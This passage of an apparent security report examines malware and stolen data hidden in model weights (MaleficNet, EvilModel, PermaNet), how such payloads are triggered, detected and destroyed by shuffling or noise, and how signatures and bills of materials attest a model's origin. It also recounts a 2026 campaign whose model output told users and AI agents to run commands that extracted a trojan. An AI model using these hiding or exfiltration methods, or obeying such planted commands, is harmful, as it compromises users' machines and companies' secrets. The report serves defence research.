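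*EvilModel 2.0* also uses the network to recognise its target. Wang and colleagues took the idea from DeepLocker, an earlier design for malware that attacks one chosen person. DeepLocker's network produces a decryption key when it recognises the right face, so an analyst who doesn't know the target can't unlock the malware. Wang and colleagues dropped DeepLocker's encrypted file because it would look out of place on the victim's computer. Their version hides the payload in the weights and extracts it when the network's response to an input matches a stored pattern. An analyst who had the extraction code could probably recover the malware, but would struggle to work out whom it was meant for. Here too, a program outside the weights has to compare the patterns and extract the payload.

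MaleficNet comes closest to a payload that starts itself. Hitaj and colleagues put the code that extracts the payload in a PyTorch file's pickle, so loading the model ran it. They note that since PyTorch adopted a stricter default on 29 January 2025, the attack works only if the user overrides that default. They also say that safetensors blocks this route, so an attacker would need a separate program or a software flaw. Their phrase "self-executing" therefore applies to the PyTorch file under the old default, but not to the weights.

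Hitaj and colleagues' experiments with federated learning test the sceptics' argument more directly, because the attacker can send the other participants only changes to the weights. The payload reached everyone's copy of the model, but it had no trigger. They suggest that the attacker could publish a harmless-looking companion app to extract and run it, but leave building one to future work.

Wood and Stringer acknowledge most openly that PermaNet is a hiding technique rather than a complete attack, and they put the trigger "outside the scope" of their paper. They assume that a small routine runs when the model loads, perhaps from a pickle or from code that comes with the weights. Their test payload was an animated picture, so the experiment showed that they could recover hidden data, not that they could run it.

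The sceptics are right that the payload does not start itself in any of these designs. The remaining dispute is over how much an attacker gains by hiding a payload that needs help to start.

### How harmless the extracting code can look

The main reply to the sceptics is that extraction code is easier to get past a scanner than malware. Hitaj and colleagues stress that theirs consists only of arithmetic, which has no pattern for antivirus software to recognise. Wood and Stringer make the same point about PermaNet, whose extraction code contains nothing specific to the payload and could recover either a picture or a virus. The argument is weaker for some of StegoNet's methods, because their extraction code has to include a list of positions that differs for each payload.

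This reply is only partly convincing. Arithmetic can recover a program, but something then has to start it. Hitaj and colleagues describe running the recovered malware from the disk or directly in memory, and the StegoNet prototype used a standard Python command that runs text as code. Pickle scanners search for calls like these. The published tests provide little evidence about this step, because they mostly involved antivirus engines looking for known malware. In the MaleficNet tests, 32 engines failed to find the payload in the weights, but a scanner that looks for dangerous function calls doesn't need to find the payload.

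Such scanners miss a lot, as their record on Hugging Face shows. But an attacker who gets a dangerous call past them could use it to download malware, as the tiny pickles that Rapid7 analysed did. So when the machine has an ordinary internet connection, hiding the payload in the weights mainly lets the attacker avoid a suspicious download.

The extracting code could also reach the victim separately from the model. Wood and Stringer suggest that a script made up mostly of calculations on weights would attract less suspicion than malware sent the same way. Each part of the attack would then look fairly innocent, but the attack would be harder to carry out, because both parts have to end up on the same machine and the code still has to run whatever it recovers. Neither Wood and Stringer nor Hitaj and colleagues tested whether a package site or an app store would let such code through.

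### When the attacker controls only a little

The sceptics overlook that an attacker may have only partial control of a machine, such as being able to run a short piece of code while a firewall blocks unknown downloads. Malware often arrives in stages for this reason, with a small program first and then a larger one that does the damage. A model file can carry the larger program past the firewall because the victim wants the model and lets it through.

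OpenMined's *Neural Networks as Steganographic Vehicles*, an undated post from a nonprofit that works on privacy technology, suggests that hidden data in popular models could help an attacker who can deliver only a small program to the victim and can't make arbitrary network requests from the victim's machine. The post adds that this "probably has very few applications".

That seems about right. A machine that can't fetch malware often can't send out stolen files or take orders from an attacker either. The attacker is then mostly limited to sabotage, such as deleting files or stopping a system, which takes little code and so hardly needs a hidden payload. Hiding a payload in the weights makes most sense for machines that can reach a few approved sites but not the attacker's server.

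Liu and colleagues say that pictures are the usual carrier for malware hidden in other files, and that they too need a separate program to extract and run what they contain. If the sceptics were fully right, hiding malware in pictures would also be pointless, yet attackers do it. Models can hold much more than pictures, which Wang and colleagues consider too small for large malware. However, almost every computer has pictures on it, and far fewer have AI models.

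### A trigger that was a person

In the GGUF campaign of November 2026, the attacker had no control over the victim's computer at the start. The model's output included an instruction to run a command that extracted a trojan from the model file and started it. The victim ran the command, which gave the attacker control. This contradicts the claim that an attacker must already control a machine to get the extracting code to run on it.

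Because the trojan was in every copy of the file, the command didn't have to download it, though it could have. The other set of malicious models found in the same scan told AI agents to download a script, but that download depended on a hacked website staying online.

The campaign also supports the sceptics, because the attacker didn't hide the trojan in the weights. It was in one piece after the last array, where a single command could copy it out. Reassembling a program scattered through the weights would take far more code, which a user might well hesitate to paste.

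Briland Hitaj, who helped develop MaleficNet and works at the research institute SRI, says in SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* that a payload could circulate widely before something triggered it automatically. The first half of this has happened, because everyone who downloaded the GGUF models before 26 November received a payload without a trigger. But to use those copies, the attacker would need a new way onto each machine, and could bring in the malware the same way. The sceptics' argument is strongest here. The main exception is software that updates its models automatically, because an update could deliver the trigger.

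### Easier hiding places

The file format is another problem for anyone who wants to hide malware in weights. If the format can run code when the file is opened, the attacker can usually put the malicious instructions directly in that code. Otherwise, the extracting code has to come from somewhere else. GGUF falls between these cases. An attacker can use its chat template to ask a person or an agent to run something, but GGUF loaders also ignore extra bytes at the end of the file, and putting a program there is simpler than hiding it in the weights.

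This could change as software becomes stricter. If GGUF loaders began to reject leftover bytes, attackers would have more reason to hide payloads in the weights, because no loader can reject a file for having unusual but valid numbers. But they would still need to run code on the victim's machine to extract the payload, which is harder when people no longer load pickles. Stricter formats therefore might not push attackers towards the weights. Attackers might instead stop hiding malware in model files and go back to fake installers, like the script in the fake OpenAI repository.

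### Smuggling data out

The sceptics' argument fails when someone uses the weights to smuggle data out. OpenMined gives the example of a technology company employee who uploads a neural network with company secrets hidden in its weights. The upload looks like ordinary work. The recipient downloads the model and extracts the secrets on their own computer, so no code has to run on the victim's machine and the company has no extraction code to find.

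The post includes a small demonstration. One script trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with more than 95% accuracy and hid a picture in its weights. A second script loaded the network and recovered the picture, and the network seemed to work as well as before. The post left open whether the same would hold for larger networks, but in the *EvilModel 2.0* tests, the eight largest image classifiers kept almost all their accuracy with 19.9 megabytes of malware in the lower halves of some of their weights.

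Dishonest training software, which hides a customer's data in the customer's own model, is a harder case for the argument because the attacker's code does run on the victim's machine, and a sceptic could say that the attacker has already won. But the weights can still give the attacker a way to get the data out. A training system may have no open connection to the internet, so code inside it can't simply send the data away. If the owner later publishes the model, the hidden data goes out with it, without the owner knowing.

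An employee with access to secrets usually has other ways to take them, such as a memory stick or a phone camera. Hiding them in model weights is useful mainly where a company watches those routes closely but still lets staff publish models. Few companies do both, but some that do are AI developers with valuable secrets. Even a method with little capacity may be enough, since an access key takes up less than a kilobyte.

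### The record so far

In September 2026, Wood and Stringer wrote that real attacks with compromised models had so far typically hidden their payloads in code and data separate from the weights. Their wording allows for exceptions, but there are none among the attacks on public hubs described earlier, which run to the end of November 2026. As of early December 2026, this report therefore records no confirmed attack outside a laboratory that hid its payload in the weights.

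The lack of known cases is fair evidence that criminals rarely deliver malware this way, but almost no evidence about whether anyone uses weights to smuggle out stolen data. If the code that extracts hidden malware comes in a pickle or a Python file beside the weights, scanners have some chance of noticing it, though a scan of models would miss extracting code that arrives in a separate package. Stolen data in a published model would be harder still to discover, because the thief keeps the extracting code and the model works normally for everyone else.

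## Detecting and destroying data hidden in weights

A defender can test a model's weights for signs of hidden data (steganalysis) or change the weights so that nobody can recover any data hidden in them (neutralization).

A detector looks for traces of particular hiding methods, so its builders need a good idea of what the attacker did, and usually examples of clean and altered models to learn from. Destroying hidden data requires only a correct guess about what the extraction code relies on, such as each weight keeping its exact value or its place in the file. But this alters harmless models too, and the defender never finds out whether a model contained hidden data.

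### What replaced bits leave behind

If an attacker replaces the lowest bit of every weight, about half the weights stay unchanged because that bit already matches the payload. Replacing two bits leaves about a quarter unchanged, and replacing eight leaves only about one in 256. Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, counted the unchanged weights in models they had altered and found roughly this pattern. Replacing more bits also changes each weight by a larger amount, which makes the attack easier to detect.

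The defender also has to know what untouched bits look like. The leading bits of trained weights follow patterns, because training leaves many weights near zero and few large ones. The lowest bits look nearly random because they result from thousands of tiny adjustments. An ordinary program contains long runs of zeros and repeated instructions, so copying one into the lowest bits can leave a visible pattern.

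Encrypting the program first removes that pattern. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* that an encrypted payload can look like random noise. The attacker then replaces random-looking bits with other random-looking bits, and a statistical test on them can't detect the change.

Hidden data is easier to detect when the low bits should be zero. Converting a bfloat16 model to 32 bits leaves the lower half of every weight zero, so a payload hidden there would be obvious to anyone who checked. A defender can also easily check a supposed exact copy of a known model by comparing it with the original. That doesn't work for a fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning itself changes nearly every weight.

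### Trained detectors

Most detectors are classifiers trained on clean and altered models. *Steganalysis of neural networks based on parameter statistical bias* describes an early one that uses statistics of the weights. The paper reports that the hiding methods it examined inevitably bias those statistics, and that the detector works even with small payloads. That bias can't be inevitable for every hiding method, because encrypted data in the low bits of weights can look like the random bits it replaces. *Calibration-based Steganalysis for Neural Network Steganography* (2023) presents detectors for the methods that Song and colleagues designed in 2017 to steal training data. Gilkarov and Dubin later warned that these detectors might not recognise newer methods such as MaleficNet.

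Gilkarov and Dubin's 2023 detectors looked for malware that had replaced bits of a model's weights. They used four collections of small image classifiers with 32-bit weights and made 23 altered versions of each collection, replacing between one and all 23 of the mantissa bits in every weight with malware. The best detector learned directly from the weights. It did well when at least 18 bits had been replaced and was close to guessing below that. Another used a network trained to reconstruct clean models, on the theory that it would reconstruct altered ones less accurately. It was right 85% to 99% of the time when all 23 bits had been replaced and about half the time when 20 had been.

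These detectors would therefore have missed the best method in *EvilModel 2.0*, which replaces 16 bits. Even the good results may overstate how well the detectors work. Every altered model in a collection held the same malware in the same place, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that one program.

Some of the scores were well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. One classifier was right only 25% to 34% of the time with ten bits replaced. This is probably because the clean and altered copies of a model were nearly identical at that point, so a classifier trained on the clean copy would label the altered copy "clean" too.

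Gilkarov and Dubin's next detector, *Model X-Ray* (2024), learned from only six models, three of them altered, whereas the earlier work had used about 40,000. They turned each model into a picture by splitting every 32-bit weight into its four bytes, using each byte as the brightness of a grey pixel, and shrinking the result to a fixed size of at most 256 by 256 pixels. They then trained a network to place pictures of clean models close together and pictures of altered ones elsewhere, and gave each new model the label of the nearer group.

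They trained the detector on three well-known image classifiers and tested it on five others with up to 10 million weights. The better of its two versions was always right when malware had replaced at least six bits of each weight, an embedding rate of 19%. On larger classifiers with different malware, it was right at least 70% of the time when six or more bits were replaced, and always right at 16 or more. Unlike the 2023 detectors, it could therefore detect malware that filled the lower half of each weight, even in designs it wasn't trained on.

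The abstract's claim that it works at a 6% embedding rate "in some cases" is weaker. At that rate, which corresponds to two replaced bits per weight, the best accuracy was between 55% and 65%, not much better than chance.

Gilkarov and Dubin also tested these detectors on MaleficNet, which they hadn't used in training. The best detector was 80% accurate, but the test set had 13 altered models and only three clean ones, so labelling every model malicious would have been 81% accurate. If the 80% is the share of all models classified correctly, the detector did no better than that. If it is the average of the separate scores for clean and altered models, the result is a real success, but the paper doesn't make clear which measure it uses. They also picked the best results from 50 training runs, so the test is weak evidence for their conclusion that the detectors generalise to unknown attacks.

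A detector for public hubs would face harder conditions than these. Gilkarov and Dubin filled the whole model with copies of the malware, but a real attacker would change only as many weights as the payload needed. If somebody hid the 11.47-megabyte GGUF trojan in a 7-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, about one weight in 600 would carry part of it. Gilkarov and Dubin tested only image classifiers with 32-bit weights, and they leave language models and 16-bit and smaller formats to future work.

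False alarms would be a problem too. Their best typical detector scored about 85% on a measure that weights clean and tampered models equally, so it could recognise as few as 70% of clean models. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly a million of Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories.

### Methods that leave fewer traces

Hitaj and colleagues also tested whether simple statistics could detect MaleficNet. They trained ten copies of the same network, hid the Stuxnet worm in one, and compared the distribution of weight values in every pair. All the pairs differed significantly, including the pairs of clean models, because training involves chance and gives different weights each time. A significant difference from a clean model is therefore not evidence of a hidden payload. The researchers also looked for the statistical shape of their own hidden signal and didn't find it. Both tests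 measure only the overall distribution of values, so a more sensitive detector might do better.

PermaNet hides data in the order of the neurons without changing any values, so a detector would have to look at the order itself. Wood and Stringer found one weakness. When all the possible orders of the 26-row table described earlier are numbered, its 88-bit message can produce only the first 3.1 × 10²⁶ of them. The remaining 23% can't contain a message, so a defender who knows how the attacker numbers the orders could accept only tables with those orders and be certain that they were clean.

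This would reject a great many clean models. For any table, fewer than half of the possible orders fall in the range that no message can produce. Mistral 7B has 33 orderings that can each hold part of a message, so a clean copy would pass on all 33 less than once in eight billion times. The rule could work only if publishers reordered their models to satisfy it. An attacker who uses a secret numbering also leaves no such trace, and Wood and Stringer conclude that defenders can't rely on detection.

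### Noise, fine-tuning, pruning and quantization

Dubin (2023), in *Disarming Steganography Attacks Inside Neural Network Models*, assumes that attackers have endless ways to hide data, and so treats every model as suspect and disturbs its weights instead of looking for each method. This works well against simple bit replacement, because fine-tuning, pruning or rounding destroys the payloads of both StegoNet and EvilModel.

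MaleficNet's spreading and error correction make it much harder to disturb. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, tested random noise against it. This table gives the accuracy of four clean image classifiers after they added noise of increasing size to every weight:

| Typical size of the noise | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 80.8% | 81.9% | 69.0% |
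| 0.0001 | 74.4% | 80.8% | 81.9% | 69.0% |
| 0.001 | 74.0% | 48.8% | 81.6% | 69.0% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 61.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Noise of 0.0001 barely harmed the models and had no measurable effect on MaleficNet's signal. Noise of 0.1 defeated MaleficNet, but it also reduced the classifiers to guessing among 1,000 categories. Adding noise is therefore a reasonable defence against simple bit replacement but useless against MaleficNet.

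Fine-tuning changes the weights more than light noise does, while keeping the model useful. Hitaj and colleagues retrained classifiers that carried Stuxnet and measured the hidden signal's strength relative to the noise as training went on. The payload stays readable as long as this ratio is above zero decibels, the point where signal and noise are equally strong. In each network the ratio fell at first and then levelled off as the weights settled, at about 7.5 decibels in VGG11. Retraining on a harder task weakened the signal more than retraining on an easy one, but the researchers think it would take many varied retrainings to destroy the payload.

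Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues checked this independently with five sizes of ResNet and payloads of up to 10 kilobytes. They retrained each network for 1, 5, 25 and 50 passes through the training data. The payload failed in one of those 20 tests, in ResNet50 after 50 passes.

They also tested pruning. With half the weights set to zero, every payload survived and the networks kept at least 97% of their original accuracy. With three quarters set to zero, the three largest networks lost the payload and more than a fifth of their accuracy. The smallest, ResNet18, still held its payload with 95% of its weights set to zero, though its accuracy was then little better than chance.

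In the *NeuPerm* tests, by contrast, pruning just 1% of the weights cut ResNet50's accuracy from 81% to 55%. The two groups probably chose the weights differently, since removing the smallest 1% normally does almost no harm. The tasks also differed, with ten categories in one case and 1,000 in the other. Nobody has found a level of pruning that reliably removes MaleficNet and leaves a good model.

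Removing whole neurons prevents a MaleficNet payload from being extracted, according to Hitaj and colleagues, because extraction depends on the weights being in the expected order. They think few people could remove neurons well, as it takes expertise and data similar to the model's training data. An attacker could also remove the spare neurons before hiding the payload, so that removing more would damage the model.

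Quantization is the most interesting of these defences because many people already use quantized models. Hitaj and colleagues write that quantizing a model destroys a MaleficNet payload already in it, but their Llama 2 experiments showed that an attacker can still hide one afterwards. They expect ordinary users to download a quantized version rather than make their own. That seems right for most people, and it means that whoever made the quantized version could have hidden a payload in it after quantizing.

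The evidence that quantization destroys MaleficNet payloads is weaker than it sounds. Gilkarov and Dubin complain that MaleficNet's developers never demonstrated it. Mild quantization may not be enough, because rounding to eight bits typically moves a weight by a few thousandths or less, and the payload survived random noise of about that size. Four-bit rounding is much coarser. Quantization should be tested at several levels before anyone relies on it as a defense.

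Smaller number formats leave less space for hiding data by simple bit replacement. Agrawal and colleagues found that 16-bit weights would have worked about as well as 32-bit ones in their malware classifiers, and that eight bits would have been more than enough for some. They recommend using smaller formats to reduce the spare space. This helps most when someone other than the potential attacker shrinks the weights.

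In federated learning, the central server could remove neurons from the finished model, or quantize it, before sending it out. But participants receive a new version after every round, so one of them could extract the payload from an earlier version. Hitaj and colleagues point to *split learning* as a safer arrangement. Each participant holds only part of the network and exchanges the numbers that pass between the parts, not the weights, so MaleficNet can't reach the shared model. Split learning needs more communication and closer coordination, and fewer organisations use it.

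### Shuffling the neurons

Defenders can also use PermaNet's method of reordering neurons, by shuffling the neurons in each layer at random. The whole payload is still in the file, but the extraction code reads its pieces in the wrong order. MaleficNet's error correction can repair bits damaged by noise, but it can't return thousands of weights to their original positions.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues shuffled the weights of each layer and added a step after each layer that restored the original order of its outputs. This destroyed the MaleficNet payload in all five ResNets with no loss of accuracy, but the extra steps made the networks 26% to 48% slower. Shuffling only some of the weights reduces the slowdown. Shuffling about a quarter was enough to destroy the payload in the larger networks, and about three quarters in the smaller ones.

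The defender can avoid the slowdown by also rearranging the next layer's weights to match, since the network then needs no extra steps. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues considered this but worried that an attacker's extraction code could try several orders until one worked. That seems unlikely to succeed in a layer with thousands of neurons, which has far too many possible orders to try.

NeuPerm matches neighbouring layers in this way. Gilkarov and Dubin tested it on four image classifiers and Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. They used MaleficNet to hide up to nine malware samples in each model, then measured the signal before and after shuffling. Shuffling reduced the signal from about 7 to between −0.9 and −2.1 in Llama, and to much lower values in the classifiers, which made the payloads unreadable in every case.

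NeuPerm reorders the layers' internal neurons and the blocks of the *attention* mechanism, which lets a language model relate words to one another. It doesn't change the large tables that turn text into numbers and back. It moved 76% to 100% of the weights in the classifiers but only about 60% in Llama. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that a payload small enough to fit in the unmoved weights would survive.

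They also argued mathematically that shuffling makes recovery nearly impossible. If each of a payload's 1,000 bits has a 99% chance of staying in place, the chance that they all stay is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. This assumes that the bits move independently, but weights in the same row move together, so a payload that fits in one row survives either whole or not at all.

Wood and Stringer's tests show why this matters. They hid payloads in one table of TinyLlama at a time, using MaleficNet and older methods, shuffled the model, and tried to recover the data. NeuPerm's shuffling destroyed the payload in these shares of trials:

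| Where the payload was | MaleficNet | Replaced bits, small payload | Replaced bits, large payload | Signs of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (text to numbers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary layers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention | 77% | 77% | 98% | 98% |

The zeros occur because NeuPerm doesn't change the embeddings. The 77% comes from the small number of attention blocks. TinyLlama has four per layer, which can be arranged in only 24 orders. Seven of those orders leave at least two blocks in place, and MaleficNet can then recover its data from the blocks that haven't moved. A small payload made of replaced bits survives if the one block that contains it doesn't move, which happens a quarter of the time. Larger models don't have many more blocks. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, has eight, so a small payload in one block would survive an eighth of the time.

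Wood and Stringer's own method destroyed the payload in every trial in all twelve combinations, because it differs from NeuPerm in two ways. First, it reorders the long list of numbers that a language model passes from each layer to the next, and does so throughout the model, which moves every weight, including those in the embeddings. Second, it uses only orders in which no number keeps its original position. Wood and Stringer find such an order by drawing random ones until one qualifies, which takes fewer than three attempts on average.

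Destroying a PermaNet payload also requires shuffling the neurons inside each layer, because most of the message is in their order. Wood and Stringer did both shuffles on the copy of Mistral 7B that they had filled with an animated picture, and could no longer recover the picture. The basic method doesn't cover a few groups of weights in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, so the researchers also shuffle those models' experts and attention blocks.

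Wood and Stringer say that their method neutralizes all known techniques for hiding malware in weights. They tested it against MaleficNet, bit replacement and sign mapping, and reasoned that the remaining variants also depend on each weight's position. The reasoning is convincing for the techniques published so far, but Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues expect that someone could design a technique that tolerates shuffling, though it would probably hold less data.

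Shuffling the neurons has no effect on a backdoor, because the network computes the same function as before. It also erases any watermark the owner stored in their order, including in a stolen copy.

### How much the answers change

Shuffling changes a model's answers slightly through rounding, as PermaNet does.

Shuffling has little effect on the accuracy of image classifiers. Three of the four in the *NeuPerm* tests kept exactly the same accuracy, and VGG11 lost 0.002 percentage points. Llama-3.2-1B scored 18.09 on a reading test before shuffling and 18.01 after, a difference well within the variation between runs. But a score of 18 out of 100 is so low that moderate damage might not show up in it.

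Wood and Stringer compared the next piece of text that each model thought most likely before and after shuffling. These are the averages over five random shuffles:

| Model | Same first choice | Same ten likeliest choices |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 98.8% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.1% | 73.6% |

For comparison, eight-bit quantization left 97.6% of TinyLlama's first choices unchanged. Wood and Stringer describe GPT-OSS's output as essentially unchanged too, but this is slightly overstated, since its first choice differed at about one position in 34. The differences probably arise mostly where two continuations were nearly tied, so answer quality should hardly suffer. But a long answer would probably differ somewhere, and the text would diverge from that point. This matters to people who need to reproduce a model's output exactly, such as a laboratory rerunning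 a published test.

A defender with enough memory can remove nearly all of the change by running the shuffled model in 32-bit arithmetic.

### A file that no longer matches

Publishers often provide a model's hash so that users can confirm that their download matches the released file. A digital signature also lets users check who issued the file. Changing a single byte changes the hash, so a neutralized model fails both checks. If users each shuffle their own copy at random, their files will also differ from one another, so they can't check their copies against each other's.

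A company can solve part of this problem by checking the publisher's hash when the model arrives, neutralizing the model, and then recording a new hash for its own copy. Staff can compare later downloads with the new hash. The company has to protect that record, and outsiders have to trust its claim that the new file came from the original.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that loading libraries could shuffle a model's weights in memory by default each time they open it. The file on disk would still match the publisher's hash, but it would also still contain the payload, which a program could extract by reading the file directly.

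Neutralization also has to start with safe access to the weights, because loading a malicious pickle to shuffle them would run its code. Wood and Stringer suggest working in an isolated environment, separating the weights from any accompanying code, or altering the file without loading it. Safetensors files don't have this problem.

A hub could do the work once for everybody, which would protect users who have never heard of the problem, but it has yet to see such an attack. It would have to rewrite publishers' files, and the published hashes would stop matching unless publishers reissued them. Wood and Stringer's tool depends on how a model's tables fit together, so someone has to extend it for each new design, although they think software could work this out automatically in many cases. On a site with more than three million repositories, some of which bring their own Python code, many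 unusual models would be left out.

Individual users have less reason to shuffle a model's weights. Someone who downloads a model from its original developer and checks the hash gains little from it, unless the developer is the attacker or has been attacked. Shuffling makes more sense for a model from a stranger, but even then most of the danger comes from the code, templates and extra bytes in the download, which the user should deal with first.

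Neutralization makes the most sense for companies that publish models. A developer can shuffle a model just before release and compute the hash afterwards, so users never see a mismatch. Shuffling would also destroy any stolen data that an employee or a malicious training tool had hidden in the weights by the published methods. The company knows its model's design and can run its usual tests on the shuffled version before release.

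## Signatures and records of a model's origin

Provenance is verifiable evidence of who made a model file, what they made it from, and whether anyone has changed it since. Before loading a download, a user can check a hash to confirm that it is the file the publisher released, and a signature to confirm who the publisher is. Bills of materials and build records attempt to document how the publisher made the model, with much weaker results so far.

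These checks compare a download with what somebody released, so they can reveal any later change to the file. They don't look for anything harmful, so they don't help if the publisher is the attacker.

### Hashes and pinned versions

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, the usual choice for models, produces 64 characters, and flipping one bit of a 14-gigabyte model gives a completely different result. In practice, an attacker can't make a different file with the same hash.

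The publisher posts a hash of the model file, and the user computes the hash of the downloaded copy and compares the two. This catches a damaged download or a tampered copy on another site. It fails if an attacker takes over a page that hosts both the file and the hash, because the attacker can then replace both.

Users can also *pin* a model, which means recording one exact version and refusing any other. Hugging Face keeps each repository's history and gives every change an identifier, which a user can pass to the loading library. If the user doesn't, the library fetches the newest version. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a pinned hash can show that the bytes haven't changed, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with.

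Someone who had pinned the first version of the GGUF trojan models of November 2026 would have avoided the poisoned chat template, but the pinned file would still have contained the trojan.

### How a signature works

A publisher who signs models has two matching keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to give away. The signing program computes the model's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. An attacker who takes over the download page can replace the file and its hash, but can't produce a signature for the new file that matches the publisher's public key.

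The publisher has to protect the private key for years, and users have to find the right public key. Publishers and users often fail at these tasks. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that key problems, such as expired or missing public keys, caused over 99% of 2023 signature failures on two large software registries, Maven Central for Java and PyPI for Python.

Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing identity, such as an email address or an automated build system, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for about ten minutes. The signer uses the key to sign the model, then discards it. A public log records the signature and certificate, so anyone can confirm later that the signing took place within those ten minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* adds that companies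 can watch the log for models that a rogue insider has signed in their name.

This design had a serious flaw until recently. According to *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, Sigstore accepted a malformed public key for which one fixed signature was valid for any file. An attacker who stole a single login token could therefore have kept producing valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. People who check models are protected only once they install the fixes, because the main model-signing tool is built on Sigstore's Python software.

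### Signing a whole model

One unsigned file in a model's folder is enough for an attacker. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on systems whose owners had signed only some of the files, such as the weights. The attack used templates and other supporting files, which people often edit after signing. According to the paper, signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs would prevent the attack completely, but public hubs rarely do this.

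The OpenSSF Model Signing project is the main attempt to make signing everything easy. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it with Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first stable version on 4 April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. They recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature at upload, at deployment, and whenever someone uses the model to build another.

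The project published its signature format that June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing tool hashes every file in the model and signs a list of the hashes. The checking tool hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model doesn't change and the method works with any format. A publisher can sign with Sigstore, a company's existing certificates or an ordinary pair of keys.

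The list also protects against added files. IBM signs its Granite language models this way and tells users to make sure before checking that nobody has added, removed or modified any files. A Python file or pickle added beside the weights should therefore make the check fail.

### Who signs, and who checks

Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. Signed models carry a badge, and users can verify the signatures themselves with Nvidia's public certificate. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that Nvidia published that copy, but users have to trust Nvidia that it matches Meta's original.

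IBM calls its own model signing experimental. Google's Kaggle, another model hub, has tried signing models automatically as people upload them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the project "integrated" signing into NGC and Kaggle, but describes the Kaggle version as a prototype and an experiment.

Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026), a study of how companies deliver models to their servers, says that publishers are adopting signing but downloaders still have to set up checks by hand. Red Hat ships a tool that checks a model's signature before the program that uses the model starts, but administrators have to mark which programs the tool applies to.

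Nobody seems to have published a count of the models on Hugging Face that carry an OpenSSF signature, or of the users who check one. The most recent figures on signing there are from 2023, before the project's first stable release, and concern an older practice in which uploaders sign individual changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* compared this with three software registries:

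| Registry, 2023 | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Uploaders to Hugging Face had signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes, and the site marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys and declined a request from researchers for them, so nobody outside the company could check a signature independently or find out why the others, which weren't necessarily forged, weren't marked valid. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) had earlier found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories.

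Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures, which is probably why it has so many. But more than a quarter of them failed the researchers' checks, so requiring signatures doesn't guarantee usable ones. Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing*, warn that awkward tools can lead people to set up signing wrongly or skip verifying signatures.

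Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face may change this, since a company that signs all its own models would then control the largest hub. A hub could sign uploads automatically fairly easily, but getting millions of users' software to reject unsigned models would be much harder, because nearly every older model would stop loading.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. Software companies use these lists to quickly find which of their products include a faulty component. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for these lists, have begun to add fields for AI, such as a model's training datasets, the model it was adapted from, its licence and its known limitations.

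Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. A free tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, filled in each bill from the model's page and scored it out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and none was above 68.7. Every bill had the required fields, such as a serial number and format version, but the part on how the model works and what it is for was only about 20% complete on average. About 73% of the bills included a licence and 39% included any datasets.

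Less popular models have even less documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found training data listed in the labels of 7.1% of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, and a base model listed in 29.6%. Some of the models with no base model listed may not have had one.

The score measures whether a field is filled in, and the tool fills it with whatever the uploader wrote. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026, with its copied description, would probably have received much the same bill of materials as the real model. A bill of materials made this way is useful for organizing honest publishers' models, but it is poor evidence about dishonest publishers.

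Signing a model's bill of materials would at least show who vouches for it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved a plan for this in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), and the OpenSSF format reserves space for such details. Some companies already act on these lists. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that rejected a validly signed model because its bill of materials showed an unacceptable licence.

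### Build records and training

The system that made the file writes the build record, not the person who uploaded it. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA, a widely used framework for such records, has the build system record who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of all inputs. The system then signs the record.

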